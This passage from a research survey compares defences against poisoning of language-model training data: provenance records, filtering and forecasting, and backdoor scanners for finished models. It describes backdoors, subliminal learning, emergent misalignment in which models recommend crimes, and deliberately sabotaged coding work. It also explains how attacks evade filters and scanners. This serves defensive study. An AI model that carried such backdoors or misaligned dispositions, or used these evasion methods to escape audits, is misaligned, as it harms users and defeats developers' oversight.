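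The Coalition for Secure AI makes the most specific recommendations for developers. It wants a manifest with the exact version, origin and hash of each source, the number of tokens, and every processing step. The manifest should cover pretraining, fine-tuning and validation data. The Coalition also wants developers to sign checkpoints and verify them before the next stage of training. Google's simpler internal catalogue gives every version of a dataset a unique identifier and records its owner, location, format, contents and hash, so that engineers can trace a training job to the exact version it used.

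Some of the advice is poorly suited to large language models. The Australian guidance recommends real data over synthetic data, but most of Olmo 3's midtraining mix was synthetic, and I doubt any leading developer would stop using synthetic data. The guidance also recommends training several models on different subsets of the data and comparing them. That could expose a poisoned subset, but few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model several times.

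The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Developers worried about backdoors with rare triggers should ignore that recommendation, given the results of the dilution experiments.

This is partly because the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI. A hospital or ministry usually has a few dozen suppliers and can ask each one for a signature, but a laboratory that trains on billions of web pages can't ask every source for one.

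### The European Union's training-data summary

The agencies' guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content, even if it releases the model openly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. If a company keeps training a model on new data that affects the summary, it must update the summary at least every six months.

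The summary covers every stage of training. How much a company has to reveal depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
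| The company's own web crawling | Crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Which of its services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market |
| Other data, such as paid human labelling | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. Small companies can list fewer domains. No company has to disclose the exact mix, and each reports its amount of text only as under 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same middle range as a corpus 5,000 times smaller.

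The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so judging it purely as a security measure is unfair. It still has some security value, because researchers who discover that a well-known public dataset is poisoned can look up which models used it.

However, the form's list of web domains covers only pages that the company crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. A company that uses Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to list the domains inside it. Most of Olmo 3's pretraining mix came from Common Crawl, so a summary for a similar model might not show whether the training data included the Pravda network. The form also reveals least about privately bought data, where the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few poisoned examples could do the most damage.

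Enforcement began a year after the duty itself. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also applies to a missing or deficient summary. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

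The office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission says that it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The office would have trouble doing so, because the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It also has more urgent work, since the first real test of the rules came from incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). For now, outsiders mostly have to trust that the summaries are accurate.

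### Signed, unaltered and still poisoned

Critics can accept that all these mechanisms work and still object that they address the wrong problem. Provenance shows where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not what a model will learn from it. The prankster could sign all his marmalade pages, and the signatures would prove that the pages were his. The false article about biological laboratories that Llama memorised did come from RT. Data that looks harmless to an honest supplier can also make a model worse.

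The security engineers don't really dispute this. The NSA and its partners quote a description of content credentials, a kind of signed label for media files, according to which the labels can't establish whether the content is true. They also want suppliers to certify that their data is free of "known compromised data", but an honest vendor could certify a dataset containing a backdoor that nobody has discovered yet. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that Google's controls address nearly every risk in their paper, but they leave the quality of a model's behaviour to another paper.

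Signatures and hashes would not catch the poisoned-environment attack on agents, because the developer would legitimately sign the poisoned recordings and every hash would match. A processing record could still help if it listed each page and tool the teacher model opened, but an ordinary bill of materials would list only the model and the dataset.

The other half of the objection is that most web pages have no accountable signer. Websites use certificates for encryption, but a certificate shows only who currently controls a domain, and someone who buys a lapsed domain can get a new certificate for it. The NSA and its partners admit that their hash checks don't work for a web crawl. They suggest that developers trust an item only when it appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them.

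I don't find this suggestion very promising for text. A propaganda network can put the same story on dozens of sites it owns, while an expert's page about an obscure subject may be the only one. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, so they would have to count the copies first. The agencies may have doubts too, because they advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't properly vet until there are better ways of establishing trust. That advice is reasonable for a ministry training a small classifier, but a company that wants to build a competitive language model will not follow it.

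### Fewer attackers and cheaper repairs

Defenders of provenance reply that it is worth having even if it doesn't prove data harmless, because it reduces the number of people who can attack. Anyone can publish a web page, but only a vendor, one of its workers or someone who breaks into its systems can alter a signed fine-tuning dataset. Those people have contracts and reputations to lose, and the developer can find them afterwards.

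How much this helps depends on the number of suppliers as well as their quality. If each of *n* suppliers independently has a probability *r* of delivering poisoned data, the probability that at least one of them does is

$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

One of the LFM2 fine-tuning datasets drew on 79 sources. If *r* is 0.1%, an invented figure, the probability is about 7.6%. Cutting the list to 20 equally reliable sources would lower it to about 2%, as would making each of the 79 roughly four times as reliable. Signatures reduce the number of sources or make them more reliable only if the developer acts on them, such as by refusing unsigned data, dropping suppliers it can't identify, and paying for better ones.

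A vendor's signature also covers data the vendor gets from others, including contractors who secretly use a language model to do their work. The developer knows which vendor is responsible for the data but not who wrote it, so it also has to ask the vendor for records.

The reply is stronger on recovery. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that after an attack, good records show which models need examining and retraining. Such records can also greatly reduce the amount of retraining. If the poison was in a dataset used only for fine-tuning, a developer with a clean, signed checkpoint from before that stage can keep its pretraining and midtraining and repeat only what followed.

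This doesn't work for poison scattered through a pretraining corpus. If *k* poisoned pages are in random positions, the first one appears on average after a fraction

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the training. For 250 pages that is 0.4%, so the last clean checkpoint would come from almost the beginning of the run, and going back to it would save practically nothing.

Records may still make a cheaper repair possible in that case. A developer who can find the poisoned pages can read them to learn the trigger and the planted behaviour, then train directly against that behaviour, which worked well on the German-language backdoors. The repair might only suppress the backdoor, so the developer would need to keep testing for it, but unlike most defenders, it would know what to test for.

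All of this depends on someone first discovering that the data is bad. A ledger can identify every model that trained on a dataset, but it can't show whether the dataset is bad. I think the case for securing sources is strong for data that developers buy or commission, where there are few enough suppliers to hold to account and a small amount of poisoned data can do a lot of harm. For web pages, hashes and records are worth keeping mainly because they cost little and nobody can create them later.

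## The view that data must be inspected before training

A signature can't show that a dataset is bad, so someone has to inspect the data itself. Those who favour inspection want it done before training, when a developer can remove a bad document by simply deleting it from a file. A developer who finds the problem later has to retrain the model or settle for a repair that may only hide the behaviour. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Forecasting* that if a developer repeats safety training each time the model fails a test, the model may learn to pass the tests, or even to conceal its misalignment.

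### How developers examine data that nobody can read

The simplest tool is a blocklist, which filters out every document that contains certain words. It is fast enough for a whole web crawl but can't distinguish a history of germ warfare from a manual for it. Developers therefore often add a *classifier*, a small model trained on labelled documents to estimate the probability that a new document is unwanted. They discard documents whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more bad documents but also more good ones.

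In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind to find biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The first check used a blocklist that a Llama model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed and needed no further check. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could then examine the rest. The team estimated that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The share of processor time was evidently larger, since the whole filtering run took about 2,900 processor-hours (80 processors for a day and a half) and *Alignment Pretraining* puts the training of a similar model at about 20,000. Filtering still took far less processor time than training the model a second time would.

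A language-model monitor is more flexible because a developer can ask it whether a document gives subtly bad advice or seems to promote somebody, without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. But running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so monitors suit post-training data better. They also miss a lot, as the guardrail models did with the poisoned agent recordings.

*Anomaly detection* looks for data that differs from a trusted reference, so the developer doesn't have to specify what is bad. If the word "marmalade" appears on one in 100,000 ordinary web pages but on one in five pages of a new dataset about lighthouses, it is 20,000 times as common there, and somebody should read those pages. Other methods use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar numbers, and then flag the outliers. Draganov and colleagues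 confirmed that a word-frequency check and a language-model judge both stop standard poisoning attacks. But most unusual pages on the open web are harmless, and an anomaly detector could easily discard the only good page on an obscure subject.

Developers can also work backwards from a behaviour to the examples that caused it. Let *g<sub>z</sub>* be the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, which is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Let *g<sub>y</sub>* be the same list for an unwanted answer *y*. A simple training step on *z* with learning rate *η* changes the weights by −*η g<sub>z</sub>*, so the loss on *y* changes by about

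$$\Delta L_y \approx -\eta\, g_y \cdot g_z$$

If the product of the two gradients is large and positive, training on *z* made the unwanted answer more likely. A developer can rank examples by this product and leave the worst out of the next run. Chen and colleagues consider tracing slow and expensive, because someone must first train the model and notice the fault. A developer could trace faults in a small trial model before starting the large run, but the small model might not have the same faults.

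Commercial developers disclose little about their own filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is more open than some, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data for the language model Beam, and promises detection of more specific harms in future. None of these filters would remove a fluent page praising marmalade. O'Brien and colleagues complain that no leading developer that mentions filtering for harmful content says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filtering worked. Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade, but it also means outsiders cannot judge whether the filter is any good.

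### 250 poisoned pages among 260 million

If 250 documents in a corpus of 260 million are poisoned, a filter that detects 90% of poisoned documents will remove 225 and leave 25. If the filter also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it will discard about 260,000 of them.

This is a good result for the developer. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so 25 would probably fail too. Losing 0.1% of the clean data hardly matters, since O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents without measurable harm to general abilities.

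However, only about one in 1,157 of the discarded documents is poisoned. A person who checked one a minute would need more than 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to read them all. The developer will presumably leave them unread and never learn of the attack, so the attacker can try again.

The attacker can also publish more poisoned documents. At 90% detection, an attacker who plants 2,500 gets 250 through, enough for the gibberish backdoor. Raising detection to 99% would force the attacker to plant 25,000, but that improvement may take a research project, and writing the extra pages is easy. However, thousands of pages with the same odd feature are easier for an anomaly detector to find.

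The calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents independently, which favors the developer. An attacker would probably write all 250 pages to a similar pattern. Suppose the filter catches nine patterns out of ten and treats every page of one pattern alike. On average 25 pages still get through, but there is a 90% chance that none do and a 10% chance that all 250 do. With independent misses, the chance of even 100 getting through is negligible. An attacker who can test pages against a similar filter before publishing them can raise the 10% chance.

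### What filtering changes in a trained model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The strictest filter used no classifier and discarded every document that its blocklist flagged. On the harder of two tests of the biology knowledge that filtering was meant to remove, the filtered models did no better than chance.

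The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also broke the post-training safeguards the team tested but did not affect the filtered models. This supports the central claim of the inspection view, since teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is much harder than restoring knowledge that later training suppressed.

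The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Limits on what filtering can remove matter more for poisoning. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic text made models easier to trick into harmful answers in some tests. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. On that reasoning, filtering should be less effective against a bad disposition, but it should work against a backdoor with a rare trigger if the filter can recognise the poisoned documents, because only those documents teach the backdoor.

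In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering did change a disposition. A blocklist removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that discussed AI, including stories about evil machines. Models trained with and without this filter then chose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. Before any post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, from AI safety textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

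Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. When the team left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of the data, the rates fell to 9% and 6%. The researchers attribute the difference to the filtered data containing hardly any examples of an AI facing this kind of choice. An advantage remained after identical post-training: with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model without them.

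Adding stories about *misbehaving* AI had a weaker effect, raising the first rate from 45% to 51% and leaving the second at 40%. Surprisingly, after post-training this model behaved better than the unfiltered one, so a developer can't assume that deleting every bad example will improve a model. However, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

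OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, then gave it reasoning training. The good and bad documents had the expected effects on the original questions, but the effects were smaller. They made no consistent difference on tests of realistic conversation, and average scores across the tests of agents were statistically indistinguishable whether models were trained on good documents, bad documents or neither. OpenAI didn't test filtering and deliberately left out safety training, so its results don't show whether the drop from 45% to 31% would hold at that scale.

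### Forecasting what a dataset will do

Developers use filters to assess documents, but they mostly want to know how a model will behave after training on them. Chen and colleagues tried to predict this directly. Each of their forecasting questions covers a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as flattery or resisting oversight. The forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common.

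The benchmark contains more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle fault in one field, such as business advice that flatters the customer. A separate GPT-5 check had rated all of these examples safe. Six other datasets contain accurate answers about subjects like astronomy. The remaining 16 come from two real post-training collections. Some of these are unaltered, and in others faulty examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows.

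To find the true answers, the team gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning it. A failure counted as having emerged only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The final test had 426 questions for the forecaster, using the five most capable models and datasets that it had not seen. The failure emerged in 95 of them.

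The forecaster combines four signals, all available before the model trains on the dataset:

- *α*, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs with other datasets and weaker models
- *γ*, how coherently the dataset encourages this particular failure, as scored by a language model from an auditing model's report on the data
- *B*, the highest such score for any of the failure modes, which measures how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour in general
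- *b*, how often the target model already gives the bad answer

A logistic regression, fitted to the results for the weaker models, turns these into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b)}}$$

The *w* terms are the fitted weights. Chen and colleagues used a score called AUROC to measure how well the forecaster ranks cases. AUROC is the probability that the forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The forecaster scored 0.801. With 95 cases of one kind and 331 of the other, that means it ordered about 25,200 of the 31,445 possible pairs correctly.

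Frontier language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when given a description of the case and a sample of the data and asked for a probability. Models predicting their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance, at 0.448. An open model that the team trained for forecasting reached 0.682.

These comparisons overstate how well the forecaster reads data. The base rate *α* alone scores 0.713, more than any of the frontier models, because some failures emerge far more often than others. But *α* is the same for every dataset, so it cannot help decide which of two datasets is more likely to cause a given failure. For that decision, the signals that do not require reading the data score about 0.70 and the full set scores about 0.79, so reading the data still helps. The signals *γ* and *B* are nearly duplicates, and the forecaster does just as well without *γ*.

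A forecaster with a score of 0.8 still makes many errors. This one was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, then among 100 ordinary cases, 22 of them bad, it would flag about 39, of which about 15 would actually be bad. This accuracy is enough to decide which datasets to examine first, but not to reject a dataset the developer has paid for.

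Better signals may exist inside the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers can measure this activity in their own models, but outside inspectors usually can't.

### From forecasts to cleaner data

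Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which rows to delete. They tested this on a mixture of 500 good rows, 250 flattering rows and 250 rows in which the assistant deliberately did poor work on coding tasks. A language-model classifier by itself caught only 2% of the sabotaged coding rows. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and adding the forecasting signals raised it to 21%, which still left most of the sabotage undetected.

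The benefit is uncertain on real data. The team took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public post-training set that had passed OpenAI's content filter. The forecast-based method removed 244 of them, and as a control, the team removed 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning on each version increased the rate of bad answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
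|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering beat doing nothing on all three models, but random deletion did better still on GPT-4.1. Deleting rows at random doubled the increase for one model and nearly halved it for another, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of this table. Chance alone can't explain the GPT-4.1 result, because a second selection by the forecaster gave the same ordering. Chen and colleagues say they have no tested explanation. They regard a half-point shift as too small to matter, and only the improvement on the smallest model is clearly larger than that. In automated conversations with GPT-4.1, run with the audit tool Petri, filtering showed no clear advantage over leaving the data alone.

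UltraChat may contain little to remove. When the team replaced a tenth of it with flattering business advice, forecast-based filtering cut the increase in bad answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. The test questions also contain no triggers, so a good forecast would not show whether there is a backdoor.

### Harm that no single example shows

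The strongest objection to inspection is that the harm may not be in any document. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can generalise to unsafe behaviour from pretraining data that looks benign. Three lines of research show how far a model's learned behaviour can depart from the content of its training examples.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, for example by recommending crimes or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.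 The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

A competent security reviewer could have found the flaws in that code, but predicting their effect on the model is harder. In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a class on security, and training on the same code did not cause similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the assistant's behaviour as well as to the content. A filter that examined only the code would therefore be unable to distinguish a dataset that corrupts the model from one that doesn't.

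*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict this effect. The paper finds that a model can learn the narrow fault alone, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for training to reach. A small trial run may also fail to reveal the effect. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, although other teams have since produced it with different datasets in models as small as 500 million parameters. Most of the datasets in this research are at least partly synthetic, so it is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes cause the same effect.

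Subliminal learning, the effect behind the German-speaking students in the dilution experiments, is even harder to detect by inspecting the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a student copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

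The team then repeated the experiment with a teacher that had already become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with sinister associations from the teacher's lists, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team discarded any that were wrong or looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

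Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step of this kind can't move the student away from the teacher's trait if the two models start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that learning the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight rises slightly. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

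$$s = \eta J^{\mathsf{T}} J d$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$s \cdot d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, and it is zero only if the trait left the teacher's outputs on that text completely unchanged. The argument holds whatever the text is about, but it depends on the shared starting point, because a different model has a different *J*.

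The experiments mostly support this. Training on numbers from one kind of model had no such effect on another kind, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them also had no effect. A monitor that only reads the lists would therefore probably detect nothing, even if it were another copy of the teacher's original model.

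Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk is lower for developers who update all of a model's weights. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simple trait and that more complex traits need further study.

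The last line of research concerns *inductive backdoors*, in which a model works out the trigger or the planted behaviour for itself. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues used the Terminator, a robot that kills in the first film and protects in the sequels. They trained a model only on good behaviour that fitted the sequels, but it turned malicious when told it was the year of the first film. The model knew the plot from pretraining and inferred the malicious behaviour from it. A filter for bad behaviour would have found none in the training data, because every example was good.

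Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes the same paper on a dataset of 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography. Each detail is harmless, and none identifies him by itself, but a model trained on all of them adopts his persona. A reviewer who approved each row separately would miss this combined effect.

Draganov and colleagues built an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, so they recommend auditing the trained model as well as the data.

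### Where inspection still pays

Someone who looks at the dataset as a whole can see some of this harm. A reader who saw 6,000 coding answers with a security hole in every one would be suspicious, and so might one who saw 90 details and asked whom they described. This is a reason to have an auditing model report on an entire dataset, as Chen and colleagues do, instead of judging each row separately. Their general measure of how strongly a dataset encourages misbehaviour correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that later emerged. An auditor might not notice the same material if it were scattered through a much larger collection.

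A record of which model wrote each example may protect against subliminal learning better than any amount of reading the data. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on text from earlier or experimental versions of the same model. This is common because laboratories reuse their models' successful attempts at tasks. With such a record, a developer who finds that one of those versions was misaligned could discard everything it wrote, including correct mathematics.

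The hidden attacks also require control over more of the training data. In these experiments, the researchers wrote or generated whole fine-tuning datasets. A dishonest vendor could do the same, but someone who controls only a few hundred web pages could not. That person is more likely to rely on a rare trigger, and an anomaly detector can look for the same repeated, unusual pattern that makes such a backdoor easy to learn.

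Inspection is therefore most useful for web data, where provenance is weakest. It won't stop a patient attacker who can afford ten times as many pages, but it stops careless attempts and costs a small fraction of a training run. Developers should still inspect purchased datasets in full, since they are small enough and visible faults are common. But a clean result is little evidence that a supplier didn't intend to deceive them, so they would have to look for the effects of deception in the trained model.

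## The view that the finished model must be tested

Even a developer who knows every supplier and reads every purchased dataset can't predict exactly how training on the data will change the model. Some researchers therefore want most of the effort to go into testing the finished model. Poisoned pages, careless vendors and bad generalisation from honest text all do damage by changing the model, so a good enough test could detect the damage from any of them. It could also detect an attacker's edits to the weights, even if the attacker never touched the data.

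A more practical argument is that buyers often have nothing to examine except the finished model. A hospital that downloads a model from a sharing site gets the weights and perhaps a page of description, and one that rents a model over the internet doesn't even get the weights. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI, the American intelligence agencies' research programme on backdoors, concentrated on trained models for this reason.

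A tester's options depend on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, they can only send it prompts and read its answers. *White-box access* also lets them read its weights and internal activity. Testing tools also differ in purpose. Backdoor scanners search a model for traces of a trigger, while alignment audits look for unintended behaviour of any origin.

### Years of detection contests

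TrojAI began in 2020 and ran much of its research as contests. The organisers trained some models normally and planted backdoors in others, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. Early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that sort text or detect malicious files, and in 2024 the programme added large language models.

Some programs looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models, when the team had reference models for comparison. In large models the backdoor's trace was too faint to stand out. Other programs used *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a possible misbehaviour to an input that would cause it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful method in the contests, especially as models grew, but it needs much more computing power.

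An image classifier can give only a limited number of wrong answers, so a program can take each one in turn and search for a pattern that produces it. Language models offer no such list, and the search is far larger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

and trying a million of them every second would take about a billion years. Real programs search more cleverly than this, but the trigger may also be an idea or a situation that no particular string captures.

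Reese and colleagues conclude that such difficulties make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. They also find that a detector built for one kind of model often fails on another, and that nobody can yet be certain a model is clean after removing a backdoor. They advise organisations to test models before deployment but not to rely on any single safeguard.

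### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) greatly narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well, so the Microsoft team gets the model to reproduce them and looks for the trigger in the output.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings, then collects the strings that keep recurring. Most of these are harmless, so the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It gives a candidate *x* the score

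$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta E(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\right]$$

where *P* is the set of prompts, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious. The three terms measure these signs of a trigger:

- *A* is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the candidate influences the way the model processes them. In the backdoored models this was unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the request.
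- *E* mainly measures entropy, or how unpredictable the output is. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 6.9. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for a single alternative, the entropy falls to about 0.06.
- *D* measures how likely the model still is to write what it would have written without the candidate.

The scanner then tries the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

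Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because fragments often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

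These are good results for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but the test conditions favoured it. The team planted its backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would recite a poisoned page seen once among billions during pretraining. The triggers were fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use one that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training accidentally taught models to ignore such inexact versions. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

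The last step also requires testers to imagine what behaviour a trigger might cause. To recognise the coding backdoors, the team counted security flaws in the model's code with and without each candidate trigger. A tester who didn't think to count them might have found the right trigger and seen nothing wrong. Other behaviours would need their own measures.

Tests by other researchers were less encouraging. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected two. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorisation. They had designed their backdoors to respond to attitudes or situations, which may be harder for a model to recite than a fixed phrase.

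### Comparing a model with its base

Some poisoning has no trigger to find. If a dishonest vendor supplied fine-tuning examples in which every poem mentions marmalade, the model would put marmalade in its poems whatever the user typed. Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models poisoned in roughly this way. The scanner flagged none of them and scored them no higher than clean models.

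*Localize-and-Detect* is a method for detecting this kind of poisoning. The auditor needs black-box access to the fine-tuned model and its base model, including each model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The auditor also needs a list of tasks the attacker might have targeted. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

The method starts by finding the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. Both models read the same text, and at each point the auditor compares their predictions for the next token. If *p* is the fine-tuned model's set of probabilities and *q* is the base model's, the difference is

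$$D(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

This difference is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it can't exceed about 0.69. If the base model gives "marmalade" a 1% chance at some point in a poem and the fine-tuned model gives it 60%, with the other tokens keeping their relative chances, the difference is about 0.25. Each task's score is the average difference over many points.

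Fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model's predictions, so a high score doesn't prove poisoning. The auditor takes the three highest-scoring tasks, has both the base model and the fine-tuned model answer them, and looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. For example, one poisoned model used the word "Guatemala" in 87% of its verses.

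Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method detected the poisoning and named the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. The poisoning had barely affected many of the models it missed. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the method got 45 right, compared with 11 of the other 55. This is still a serious gap, because an advertiser would pay well for a model that inserts its advertisement into 40% of answers.

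The search for repeated wording needs the comparison with the base model. Without it, the search flagged almost every poisoned model but also 28 of 30 clean ones. The search also needs a narrowed list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models.

The method fails if the auditor's list omits the attacker's task. With that task removed, it passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker can also evade detection by planting content that the base model already uses. The method missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verse, because the base model already wrote about birds. Another attack rotated among five names for the same thing, so no single name appeared often enough to be detected.

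Variety in the clean training data can also make the attack harder to detect. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the method identified the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten raised the number back to eight, but generating answers took more than three times as much compute.

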